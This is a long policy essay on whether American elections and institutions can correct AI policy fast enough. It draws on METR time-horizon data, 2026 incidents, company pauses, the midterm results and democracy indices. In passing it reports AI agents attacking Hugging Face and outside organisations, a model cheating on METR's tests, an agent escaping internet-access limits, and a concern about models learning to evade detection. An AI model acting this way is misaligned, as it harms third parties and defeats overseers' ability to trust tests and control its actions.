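Most American executive orders remain in force after the president who signed them leaves office, and about 75% have never been revoked. The number in force has grown since the mid-twentieth century. Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) proposes that how long an order lasts depends partly on features fixed when it is signed and partly on later politics, such as how much a later president disagrees with the one who signed it.

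A single order issued by Ronald Reagan in 1986 distorts the data. It revoked more than 360 executive orders, about 23% of all the revocations, which his White House described as obsolete or inactive. Leaving it out weakens Thrower's main estimates. An old order can stay in force for decades without having any effect, so neither the 75% survival rate nor the 25% revocation rate measures how well presidents correct mistakes.

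Contested orders are a better guide. In his first year George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Obama then revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. On the first day of his second term Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the order on AI safety. The last figure isn't strictly comparable because it includes memoranda, but there is no sign that new presidents are ceasing to reverse their predecessors' orders.

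*Persistent unilateral action* offers a mathematical model of why some orders survive a hostile successor. An order can strengthen the groups that benefit from it, which then make it harder to cancel. The model implies that weak groups may need a friendly president to start this process.

This could explain some of the pattern in AI policy. Biden's reporting duty fell on a few large companies and spread its benefits thinly over everyone else. It lasted less than fifteen months and created no group with the money and motive to defend it. Licences to sell chips to China, by contrast, give Nvidia revenue and customers to protect. The White House accord might create its own defenders if it lasts long enough for auditing frontier models to become a business. An American policy can therefore last because somebody profits from it, whether or not it works.

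### Why these averages say little about AI

All of these studies use the wrong time scale. Jones and Olken compared five-year averages and left out the year of a leader's death to exclude temporary turbulence. Rodrik compared whole periods before and after 1975. If an American lead in AI is a few months, such turbulence is most of what matters.

These studies also measure the wrong outcomes for this purpose. Growth can fall for ten years and recover, and a study of growth records a bad decade only as a lower number, so it doesn't separate temporary losses from harm that nobody can undo. Samples of this size can also easily miss rare disasters. If each change of leader carried an independent 1% chance of some permanent catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in 57 changes would be 0.99⁵⁷, or about 56%.

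The averages also don't describe the United States or China specifically. The United States has an unusually powerful presidency for a democracy, and China has an unusually strong party for an autocracy. Even a real difference between democracies and autocracies can be small compared with the differences within each group. Findings about mechanisms seem most likely to apply to these two countries. One example is the finding that constraints narrow the range of what a leader can do, but it rests on a disputed comparison of 29 autocrats with 22 democrats.

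Better data wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because few technologies are comparable to AI. The nearest precedent may be nuclear weapons, a dangerous technology in which two rival powers competed for a lead, and only a handful of governments have ever had to make policy for nuclear weapons of their own.

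## How fast AI moves and how fast policy follows

Averages over decades can't show whether a correction to AI policy would come in time. Measurements of how fast AI models improve, together with the dates of some of the incidents of 2026, give a rough idea of how much AI improves while Washington prepares a response.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the pace, the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. The calculation works roughly like this:

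1. METR collects software and research tasks with answers that a computer can check.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take. Where nobody has finished a task, it estimates the time.
3. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises, and finds the time at which the rate is 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, often much faster than the person would.

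Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could handle tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached about four minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 about three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026.

Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on the starting year. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The last figure had been 109 days before METR changed some of its tasks. Later in the year, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated a doubling time of about four months. The doubling time determines how much longer the tasks become between American elections, which are held every two years for the House and every four for the president.

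| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 300-fold | about 87,000-fold |
| Four months | 64-fold | about 4,000-fold |
| 196 days | about 13-fold | about 175-fold |

Over one presidential term, the fastest rate in the table gives about 500 times as much growth as the slowest, although METR took both from the same January analysis. Even the middle row gives strange results. If a model starts with a horizon of 16 hours, 64-fold growth brings it to about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. 4,000-fold growth brings it to more than 30 years of work, and nobody has a set of 30-year tasks with answers that a computer can check.

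### Why the newest values are unreliable

METR can measure a model properly only if its test includes tasks that the model fails, and including such tasks has become difficult. Its January set had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its tasks are that long.

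Cheating caused a further problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model broke the rules of the tests more often than any other public model METR had tried with the same setup, in one case by extracting the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR trusted none of these values. METR was reassured that the cheating was so easy to see. If a future model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

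Errors in the human completion times affect METR's doubling time less than its horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for such errors. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that would shift a forecast date by about five months without changing the trend much. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

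Equal multiples in AI time horizons also don't represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may reflect the easier range below 30 minutes, which models have now passed.

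METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on tasks requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

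### From benchmarks to real work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects that the horizon covers only software and that 50% is a low bar. He adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that real software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. Reliability matters a great deal if a government wants to know when AI could run an attack or a laboratory without help. It matters less for attackers who can try the same thing a thousand times.

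Companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which avoid some of these problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task on which AI succeeds 80% of the time, is about nine minutes for real research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own allowance for tasks that were unclear or impossible. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend extrapolated from METR's chart.

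OpenAI's own numbers look less comforting at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than March's agents had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Performance was uneven across types of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

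AI may also be speeding up its own development. From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and says METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR also saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had low confidence in this forecast.

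The figure of 1.9 could be too high, because it comes from Anthropic's own index of easily checked tasks and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It could also rise. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier, and that the acceleration is hard to see without data on Anthropic's unreleased models. Voters and most officials see only released models.

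Growth might slow. Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's analysis of AI-enabled coups, thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later, as could ideas that work only on larger training runs. But he argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) that a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage will hold research back. Forecasters have recently underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already scored 12 hours.

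None of this shows how long there would be to undo a harm, because a model's horizon measures skill, and harm also depends on who uses the model and what defences exist. Guesses vary widely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of somebody overthrowing the government. Mother Jones calls such views outliers even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom expect it to take a few years. The 2028 presidential election might come in time to help if the majority is right, but no election could help if Christiano's fear came true.

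### How long a response took

The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest measure of how long American policy takes to correct itself, counted here from the day the public first heard of the attack. The dates up to the accord come from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, and the deadlines come from CNA.

| Date | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
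| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 4 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 33 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 75 |
| 31 December | Internal teams and outside auditors due | 168 |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards due | 199 |

If the companies meet the last deadline, the correction will have taken 199 days. That is fast for the US government, which took three years to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes when that gap opened in October 2023, and the best models had passed 16 hours by the time BIS closed it.

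If the length of the tasks that the best models can handle doubles every four months, it roughly triples in the 199 days between July and the end of January. The standards will therefore apply to models considerably more capable than the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and an auditor who checks only for a repeat of the July break-in could miss what the newer models can do.

The lag also leaves out the time before the public learns of a problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. For about three months, nobody outside the company could have started to correct anything. OpenAI disclosed a 20 September incident, in which an agent got past limits on its internet access, within five days. Shortening this hidden period may be easier than speeding up Congress, since it requires a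 reporting rule and somebody to read the reports.

Officials also depend on measurements that arrive late. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its capacity is limited, so it may not measure a model for some time after release, or at all. The international scientific report backed by 30 countries first came out in January 2025, and by October Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, were publishing an early update because one report a year was too slow.

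### What people can still take back

A company can undo a deployment by switching the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. It can also cut off one customer, or stop a training run partway through, as OpenAI did after the September incident. These measures cost money and annoy users, but the company can later resume roughly where it left off.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds for hacking, models that anyone can download would have the July agents' skills by about mid-November, some eleven weeks before the accord's standards are due. The gap is an average over many abilities, and running a large group of agents takes a lot of computing power, so the delay for any one danger could be longer or shorter.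 The accord does nothing about developers that haven't signed it, such as DeepSeek.

A stolen model is just as hard to get back, and the company may not know that it was stolen. A law also can't make researchers forget a cheaper way to train a model once they have learned it.

Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, saying the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. If so, publishing the evidence would have been irreversible, and holding it back may have protected the American lead. But the redactions covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's judgment about a change that could matter to everyone. Mother Jones reports that critics already question METR's independence because it needs the company's cooperation. The secrecy that protects a lead can weaken the openness that is supposed to make an American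 lead safer than a Chinese one. An auditor with a legal right to see the evidence could ease this conflict, but for now the companies decide who gets access.

### Companies that stopped without an election

The fastest corrections of 2026 came from the companies. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After the September incident, it said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic halted its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

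These pauses pass the test for self-correction, because each followed a visible failure and addressed it. They also took days or weeks, while the government took months. OpenAI moved staff to safety work as well as changing its schedules. Its researchers recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, and the growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident.

It's less clear that American democracy deserves the credit. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation into the break-in only in September, and the six companies signed the accord at the end of that month, both too late to explain OpenAI's first pause. An open letter didn't produce a pause in 2023. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to stop, since a company whose agents attack other companies can expect lawsuits and lost customers. A Chinese company would have some of the same reasons, and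 the Communist Party could order it to stop.

Democracy probably helped more with publicity. Hugging Face could announce the attack without asking an official for permission, and OpenAI identified its own agents four days later. Journalists reported the shelved release. Fear of regulation may have helped too, although it's hard to tell fear from strategy. OpenAI now argues that the law should require AI companies to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It may sincerely want this, and may also prefer a federal rule it helped write to one it didn't. Either way, the pressure came more from a free press, courts and the prospect of new laws than from anyone losing an election.

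A company can also reverse a good policy as easily as a bad one. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Nobody outside the company had to approve the change, which is the same complaint critics of policy volatility make about executive orders, and Anthropic's reversal didn't require a change of president.

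However, Anthropic did pause some of its work about six months after dropping the pledge, so a company can stop without having promised to. The pauses in the summer of 2026 were short, though, and losing a few weeks to fix a problem that has already embarrassed the company is easier than stopping for a year because of a danger nobody has seen yet. The old pledge was supposed to cover that harder case, and the pauses are no evidence that any company would stop for that long.

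### Whether a lead buys time

Anthropic's *2028* paper sets a lead of 12 to 24 months as the goal. A pause as long as the response to the Hugging Face break-in, 199 days, would use up about six and a half months. That would leave about five and a half months of a 12-month lead and more than 17 months of a 24-month lead. It would use up all of a three- to six-month lead, the shorter of the two margins that Grunewald considered realistic.

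A long lead could leave time for one correction, and perhaps three, at the speed policy changed in 2026. It would be too short for a correction that has to wait for a new president, which can take four years. The lead also might not last 24 months, because open-weight developers, some of them Chinese, could be as little as four months behind.

The case for a lead is also weaker for a company than for a country. Anthropic's revised policy depends on its lead over competitors, and its closest competitors are American. According to Lee, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. When the leading company can change that quickly, every American company could feel that it has no time to stop, even if the United States is two years ahead of China. A rule binding all of them or an agreement among them would fix this. Dario Amodei,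 Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down together, but the accord that followed sets no limit on the pace.

Opponents of racing say that companies will use the lead to get further ahead. Anthropic's measurements lean that way. While America led, the rate at which the company's models improved roughly doubled. METR counted from October 2025, so most of that period came before Amodei's appeal, and the speedup can't be taken as evidence that the company ignored him. Faster development also makes the same delay in policy more harmful. At 1.9 times the old pace, 199 days brings about as much progress on Anthropic's index as a year used to, while Congress and the agencies have not sped up comparably.

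Supporters can answer that a tighter race would be worse, since a company with a Chinese rival a few weeks behind would probably skip even the short pauses of 2026. That seems right, but it supports keeping an existing lead, not speeding up to extend it. If a faster race added six months to the lead and brought dangerous capabilities forward by a year, the United States could pause for longer without losing its lead, but it would have less time in which a pause could help.

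## What votes and surveys show about correction in practice

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted in the first national election in which AI policy was a prominent issue. It was a midterm, so voters could replace the majority in Congress but not President Trump. Every American decision on AI safety that might count as a correction came before this election, so it was the first real test of whether elections correct AI policy.

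Democrats took both chambers of Congress. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports a gain of 45 House seats and the party's largest majority since the 1990 election. Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026) lists the races still open in early December, which were a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana and can't affect control of the House.

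Popper's test of a democracy was whether people could remove a government without bloodshed, and voters had just removed half of their government. Whether they were also judging its AI policy depends on which issues decided their votes.

### What voters said about AI

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. That combined 56% is the main evidence that voters gave Congress a mandate on AI.

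Journalists differ on what the question was about. Nazzaro and Frazin describe its subject as data centres, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) as AI data centres, and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* as AI and data centres. A voter angry about electricity bills could call any of these a major factor without having a view on how the government should test frontier models.

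In 2025 the polling company SSRS ran one shared survey for all the national television networks and the Associated Press (SSRS, 2025). ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026) describes the 2026 version. SSRS contacts likely voters by post, text, email and phone shortly before election day, follows up with those who hadn't yet voted, and interviews others outside polling places. It then weights the answers to match the actual result. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) shows that nearly 80,000 people answered most questions and about 39,500 answered some others. In a simple random sample of 39,500, chance alone would rarely move a figure of 56% by more than half a point. Who agrees to take part, and how they understand the question, can cause much larger errors.

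CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. CBS and NBC probably shared the SSRS survey again, in which case both are reporting the same finding.

Whether people can choose several issues or only one affects the results more than who is sampled. CBS News (2026) reports that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial when they could call several issues crucial. When pollsters ask people to pick one issue, very few choose AI. This was the result in Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), in an October NBC poll that Reason cites, and in a survey by the Republican firm Cygnal, whose founder presented it at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

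| Poll | What people had to say | Share naming AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Puck, June 2026 | Their top issue | 1% (4% as first or second choice) |
| NBC, October 2026 | The country's most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC exit poll | Whether it was crucial | 23% |
| NBC exit poll | Whether it was crucial or a major factor | 56% |

All five figures can be right. AI gave many people one more reason to vote as they did, and decided few votes by itself.

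### How each side read the result

Party leaders mostly talked about other things. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker of the House, said that Democrats had won "on affordability", while Trump blamed the Republican losses on his not being on the ballot, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*. The outgoing Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that midterms had gone badly for the president's party for more than a century. CBS News called the election a referendum on Trump and found that most voters disliked his tariffs, thought his immigration policy had gone too far and opposed the war with Iran.

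Others thought AI had mattered a great deal. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, released an exit poll by Hart Research in which Democrats led by 21 points on AI data centres among voters in battleground contests, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that likes data centres, has the opposite bias but still concluded that voters had punished Trump for supporting them. It argues that people mainly fear that data centres will raise electricity prices, so some of the anger about the cost of living is also anger about data centres.

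Reason also reports some evidence against its own view. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with little to run on. Another possibility is that Democrats in harder races were more willing to campaign on the issue.

Local ballots show opinion on data centres more clearly than party votes do, because voters could judge the issue separately from Trump, Iran and petrol prices. Voters sided against data centres on 40 of 41 local measures, approving 27 that restricted or opposed them and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed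 a new data centre in their area and still voted for Republican candidates. A party vote can therefore fail to show an opinion about AI that most people share.

These votes responded to visible harms such as higher bills and heavy water use. Some imposed bans or moratoriums, while others only urged officials to act. But even a moratorium in an Ohio township does not limit what a model can do. Tocqueville was told that democracies learn by feeling harm, and data centres are the part of the AI industry that people can see from their own streets. People outside Washington did not feel the effects of ending Biden's reporting requirement, and hardly any voters passed judgment on it.

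The prospect of an election can also change policy. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promised in 2025 to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that some permits were still getting through, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott still lost to a Democrat who wanted a full moratorium. His reversal is the kind of change that Tocqueville's account of competing politicians would predict.

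### Opinion before the vote

Most Americans had wanted tighter rules on AI for some time. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. That spring, Gallup asked people to weigh rules against speed. It found that 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. Large majorities in both parties chose the rules.

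Federal policy went against what respondents wanted for more than a year after these surveys, until Trump's voluntary order of June 2026. The Senate was closer to public opinion when it refused to freeze state AI laws, but that vote only blocked a change.

The table above suggests why the gap lasted. A politician can ignore the 80% of people who want AI rules if only 1% of them would change their vote over the issue. Companies care much more about the issue. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025, and its groups supported candidates from both parties.

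Polls like Pew's and Gallup's are a poor guide to particular rules, however. People who favour "rules" in general may disagree about every actual proposal, and few of them will have known what Biden's order required. A government that departs from majority opinion isn't necessarily wrong. But elections are supposed to correct policy by pulling it towards the majority's view, and these surveys show that this hadn't happened with AI by the end of 2025.

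Data centres may have started to change this. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Only 3% named data centres in NBC's October poll, but as Reason points out, hardly anyone would have done so in 2024.

### The delay that remains

The new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, 61 days after the vote. From then on Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor and which investigations begin, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) explains. To make law, they have three ways past the obstacles:

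1. Trump signs the bill. Most bills first need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic, so 56 Democrats need at least four Republicans.
2. Congress overrides his veto. That takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need 28 to 31 House Republicans, depending on the undecided seats, and 11 Republican senators.
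3. Congress waits for a new president, who takes office on 20 January 2029.

Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. Afterwards, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), he told the New York Times that Democrats would "have to come to us" but that he was open to good ideas. He later mentioned healthcare as a possible subject for a deal.

AI may be one of the few areas where Congress could reach the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. In the Senate, 99 members voted against a freeze on state AI laws, and a House committee voted 42 to 2 for limits on chip sales to China. Both votes were easier than the vote a safety law would need, because neither put any duty on American AI developers. The chip provisions in the defence bill may also show how far Republicans will go against the White House.

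If Congress fails, correction must wait for a new president, who would take office 809 days after the election and four years after the cancellation of Biden's order. If the length of tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 100-fold between the election and that inauguration. The earlier invented example also had a four-year delay, and most of the risk of permanent harm in it came before the correction.

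Some states can act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, Lau and colleagues report. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centres, took a hard line on them. A state can refuse a building permit without federal approval, and its attorney general can sue a company. If it tries to regulate the models themselves, it may face a challenge from the Justice Department task force that Trump set up in December 2025. Analysts also expect some projects to move to other states.

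### Plans for the new Congress

The most detailed AI proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and is now reworking it. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe three changes:

- The act would override only those state AI laws that are weaker than the federal standard, so stricter state laws would survive.
- Companies would have to report more safety incidents.
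- Companies would have to disclose and submit to audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

The reporting duty addresses a failure that has already happened, since the public didn't hear that Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations until about three months afterwards. The audit requirement would address early a problem that METR could examine at Anthropic only because the company let it in. But Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would give her a stronger bill, but she would lose the Republican best placed to find the other Republican votes she needs.

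In a second, bipartisan effort, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran will chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with more than two dozen House members so far. They want to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. That could speed up the response to an incident, but a caucus has no power to demand documents, so it would depend on what companies chose to tell it.

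Congressional committees can investigate and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate the Nvidia scandal and the chip export decisions, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Companies usually comply with subpoenas, but an administration can resist for a long time, because Congress has to rely on the Justice Department to prosecute officials who refuse, or else on slow lawsuits. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in 2019, and he testified more than two years later. A fight that long over chip licences would last until after Trump had left office.

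Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel, a temporary committee devoted to AI. By November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Semafor. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December his colleagues re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader instead, and Schumer hasn't said whether he supports one. Several rival committees might uncover more than one would, but they are less likely to agree on a bill. AI was also a small part of the party's campaign, and its agenda for the first 100 days is about the cost of living, healthcare and oversight of Trump.

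### People who live with the lead and can't vote on it

Most of the people an American lead in AI would affect live in other countries, and American AI policymaking leaves them out, much as the forestry groups Anderson describes left out women.

In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who trusted the EU was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The ten-point gap between the United States and China gives some support to the argument for an American lead, but in a typical country most people didn't trust the United States to regulate AI effectively.

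Nine of the 25 countries surveyed were EU members, which helped the EU's score. Still, people rated the EU highest even though it has no leading AI company and is known for its AI rules, which suggests that they weren't just rewarding technological success. Pew asked about regulating AI, and a person could distrust American regulators and still prefer American companies to Chinese ones. The survey also came before the H200 sales, the order against state laws and the suspension of Fable 5, so it can't show what foreigners thought of those reversals. Webley-Brown and Sukin find that trust in American nuclear promises depends little on which party governs, which gives some reason to think that the 2026 election won't change opinions much by itself.

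Foreigners have one way to correct American AI policy without voting. A company that wants to sell its models in the EU has to follow the EU's AI Act, whoever is US president. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Only a large, rich market can insist on this, which rules out countries such as Kenya.

### How experts score American democracy

Democratic backsliding, in which those in power weaken elections, courts, the press or other checks, would reduce America's ability to correct itself. Three projects try to measure backsliding.

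| Project | Who scores, and how | Recent result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, based in Sweden | Several country experts answer each of hundreds of questions, and a statistical model adjusts for how strict each expert is. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1. | The index fell by about a quarter in 2025. |
| Freedom House, based in Washington | Analysts and advisers give 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a total of up to 100. | 84 for 2024 and 81 for 2025 |
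| Bright Line Watch, run by American political scientists | Hundreds of political scientists rate American democracy from 0 to 100. | 67 after the 2024 election and 55 in February 2025, with little recovery by that autumn |

V-Dem's March 2026 report moved the United States down one category, from liberal democracy to electoral democracy. It had classed the country as a liberal democracy for more than fifty years. In an electoral democracy, elections are still free and fair enough to count, but courts, the legislature and the law constrain the government less. Freedom House still rates the United States "Free" and gives China 9 points out of 100. The gap between the two countries remains very large on both measures.

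The three projects agree on the direction of change but disagree about its size, partly because they weight institutions differently. Severe damage to one or two institutions can lower a score based on 25 questions by only three points, while V-Dem's index gives much more weight to checks on the president. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three rely on academics and other specialists who read the same news and may share the same politics.

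Andrew Little and Anne Meng, two political scientists, pressed this objection in 2024. They looked at measures that require little judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of the worldwide democratic decline that expert scores show. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that they saw little evidence of this in their data, and that counts of obvious events miss the subtler ways governments now weaken their opponents. Neither method was designed to detect the situation in Peterson's model, where an executive uses AI-assisted review to wear down oversight without breaking any rule.

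By the kind of measure Little and Meng use, the 2026 election is good news. The ruling party lost heavily, although states run by both parties had redrawn their districts in 2025 to gain seats. America 2.0's *120th Congress* (2026), a small website that tracks the handover, reported on 5 November that Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results and that Johnson had promised to swear in every winner. It had found no county refusing to certify. The Justice Department had sued to block the certification of Alaska's Senate race, but a judge dismissed the case before election day, and the Democrat won the seat. The department appealed the dismissal.

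This counts against anyone who predicted that Americans would no longer be able to vote out a ruling party. It counts much less against V-Dem, which had put the United States in a category where ruling parties do lose elections. V-Dem marked down the strength of checks other than elections, and in 2025 the president's party controlled Congress. A landslide for the opposition doesn't guarantee that those checks will recover. In December 2015 Venezuela's opposition won about two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly, and within months a supreme court loyal to the president had begun striking down what the assembly did.

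A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how far the vote should move somebody who is unsure. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that American democracy has eroded badly. Suppose also that the president's party would lose and accept the result 90% of the time in a healthy democracy, and 45% of the time in a badly eroded one, where an unpopular government can still lose control of an election. After seeing the result, she should lower the chance of bad erosion from one in two to one in three, which still leaves a lot of doubt.

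U.S. courts remain more independent than Venezuela's were, and they have already paused one attempt to punish an AI company. More worryingly, CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) reports that Trump ordered a Justice Department investigation into impeachment threats, and impeachment is one of the powers the new House could use against him. A better test of V-Dem's scores will come in 2027, when Democratic committees demand records on chip sales and AI incidents from agencies that answer to the president.
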